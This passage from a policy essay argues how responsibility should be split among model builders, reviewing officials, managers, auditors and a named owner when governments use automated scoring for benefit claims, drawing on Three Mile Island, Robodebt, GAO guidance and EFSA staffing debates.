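Elish raises the opposite worry, that blame will fall on one person who could have done little. She calls the operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, protecting the system and its makers. Within two weeks of the accident at Three Mile Island, a front-page headline blamed human error. The public heard much less about the designers of the control room, or about the managers who kept the reactor running even though they had known for weeks that a filter was clogging. Green makes a similar criticism of human oversight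 in government.

In a single scandal, blame can be spread too thinly among managers and fall too heavily on the official whose name is on the file. The official with 67 seconds per case easily becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. Separating roles helps citizens only if each person is held responsible for what she controlled.

| What went wrong in the housing office | Who could have prevented it |
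|---|---|
| The model treated two paydays in one month as a rise in income | The developer, and whoever accepted the test results |
| The threshold of 70 sent too many correct claims to investigation | The manager who approved it |
| The official had 67 seconds and no payslips | Whoever set the quota and designed the screen |
| The official had the payslips and enough time but ignored them | The official |
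| A new version of the model changed what a score of 70 meant | Nobody whose role clearly included checking |

The last row shows a kind of failure that separation can create. The developer improved the model after the manager had approved the threshold, and neither was responsible for noticing that the threshold no longer suited the model.

Thompson gives the best reason to name one owner for the whole system. He proposes overseers, specific people who monitor how an organisation works and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this work, the public knows whom to blame, even when the eventual failure has many causes. He thinks this requires new posts with precise duties, and admits the irony of adding people to solve a problem caused by having so many involved.

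For a benefits system, the owner would be a senior official whose name the agency publishes. She would have to make sure that someone fills each role, that officials have enough time and evidence, that a manager reconsiders the threshold after each change to the model, and that someone responds to audit findings. To keep the roles separate, she should not decide individual cases or choose the auditor. She also could not avoid responsibility by blaming the supplier. GAO already applies this principle to outsourced work, where managers remain responsible for monitoring the controls that a contractor performs.

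The owner needs the power to suspend the system and the money to hire reviewers. Without them, she would be blamed for failures she had little power to prevent. She may also change jobs before a problem comes to light, so the agency should keep a dated list of owners and what each one approved. Thompson supports the idea by examining what went wrong in three disasters and how commissions responded, which makes the proposal sensible but largely untested.

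With these additions, the premise supports distinct steps with a named person for each. It gives almost no support for using separate organisations, and may count slightly against it, because people in different bodies can more easily dispute who knew what. In Robodebt, one department had received legal advice against income averaging while another ran the scheme.

### Delay, cost and lost expertise

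The remaining objections are that the benefits of separation don't justify its burdens, even if the premises are true. Caputo describes a "scrutability tax" on governments, in the form of delay, expense and defensive paperwork. He argues that each new procedure made particular decisions easier to review, but together they made government harder to understand. This is a problem for anyone who supports separation as a way to help citizens. A claimant who has to deal with a supplier, an agency, a review board, an auditor and an ombudsman may struggle to find the right one.

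Separation can also spread experts too thinly. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)179* (2018) proposed reforms to improve EFSA's ability to attract excellent scientists. A government with one good team of data scientists could easily end up with two mediocre ones, one building models and the other auditing them. The best reply is to share auditors. A single outside team could examine systems in 20 agencies and would learn from each. The American committee similarly proposed standing panels for programmes that assess many chemicals and temporary panels for the rest.

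Delay is harder to dismiss, because politicians may abolish a check that is slow. EU pesticide authorisations normally expire, and a backlog of renewals has built up. The Commission has proposed unlimited authorisations for some substances. *Omnibus X* (Biteau, 2026), a letter from a French member of parliament to EFSA's director, describes clearing the backlog as one of the proposal's main aims. According to Agence Europe's *EFSA proposes alternative to unlimited pesticide authorisations in EU*, EFSA answered that about 50 more experts and a firmer refusal of incomplete applications would have a "transformative effect".

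EFSA has an obvious interest in a larger budget, but its diagnosis is plausible, because understaffing and poor paperwork would cause delays whether or not the assessors worked for a separate body. According to Food Safety Magazine, EFSA's director told a conference that "being slow does not automatically mean being safe". If a government creates an independent check but understaffs it, the reviews may be slow and still fail to work as a check.

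Governments can limit the burden of separation by matching its degree to the possible harm. The American committee wanted written assessments for important regulations, but not for every routine action. In an emergency, an agency could act at once and submit its assessment for review promptly afterwards. A city could use the same exception after a flood, paying claims immediately on a model's recommendation and auditing a sample the following month. Refusing claims on that basis would be much riskier, because a family without a home can't wait a month for a correction.

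A small office can't fill every role with different people, so GAO tells managers to design other controls when they have too few staff to separate duties. In the town with three staff, one person might maintain the model and review claims, while an auditor from a neighbouring town reinvestigates a sample each year. Daily decisions would be less independent, but the audit would still be independent and could find mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden.

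An outside audit also costs little compared with the harm it could prevent. Reinvestigating 149 cases takes one person about four weeks. Suppose this costs $8,000 and a wrongly stopped payment does $500 of harm to a household. The audit would prevent enough harm to cover its cost if it led the first housing office to avoid 16 of its 260 wrongly stopped payments the following year. Having a second person review every flagged claim would be less worthwhile. At 12 minutes each, 600 claims would take 120 hours, or 16 working days, every year, and having a second reviewer might make the first less careful.

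### The argument that survives

After these objections, the argument is longer and its conclusion is more modest:

1. Deciding how many innocent people to trouble for each error found is a political choice. Someone with public authority should make it openly, before the system affects anyone.
2. A person who builds a model should not make that choice by default. She may make it only if someone with authority has given her the power to do so.
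3. A checker improves decisions if she has evidence that the maker did not use and enough time to consider it, if she removes more errors than she adds, and if her presence does not make others careless.
4. Nobody should have the final word on their own work or on their boss's.
5. Distinct roles help people find out who is responsible if each person answers only for what she controls and a named owner answers for how the roles fit together.
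6. Separation costs time, money and expertise, so its degree should depend on how much harm a wrong decision could do.

Therefore, an agency should choose the policy rule in a separate step from building the model, and give that choice to a different person if the builder lacks the authority to make it. Where wrong decisions could do serious harm, the reviewing official should have her own evidence and a manager who gains nothing from her agreement. The auditor should come from another organisation and have full access to the agency's records. The premises give no general reason to put the other roles in different organisations. People in the different roles have good reasons to keep talking to each other, with a record of what they discuss.

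Parts of this conclusion depend on different premises. If an agency found that its officials' reviews added as many errors as they removed, the argument for that form of review would fail. But the agency would still need someone with authority to approve the threshold, an outsider to audit the results and a named person to answer for the system.
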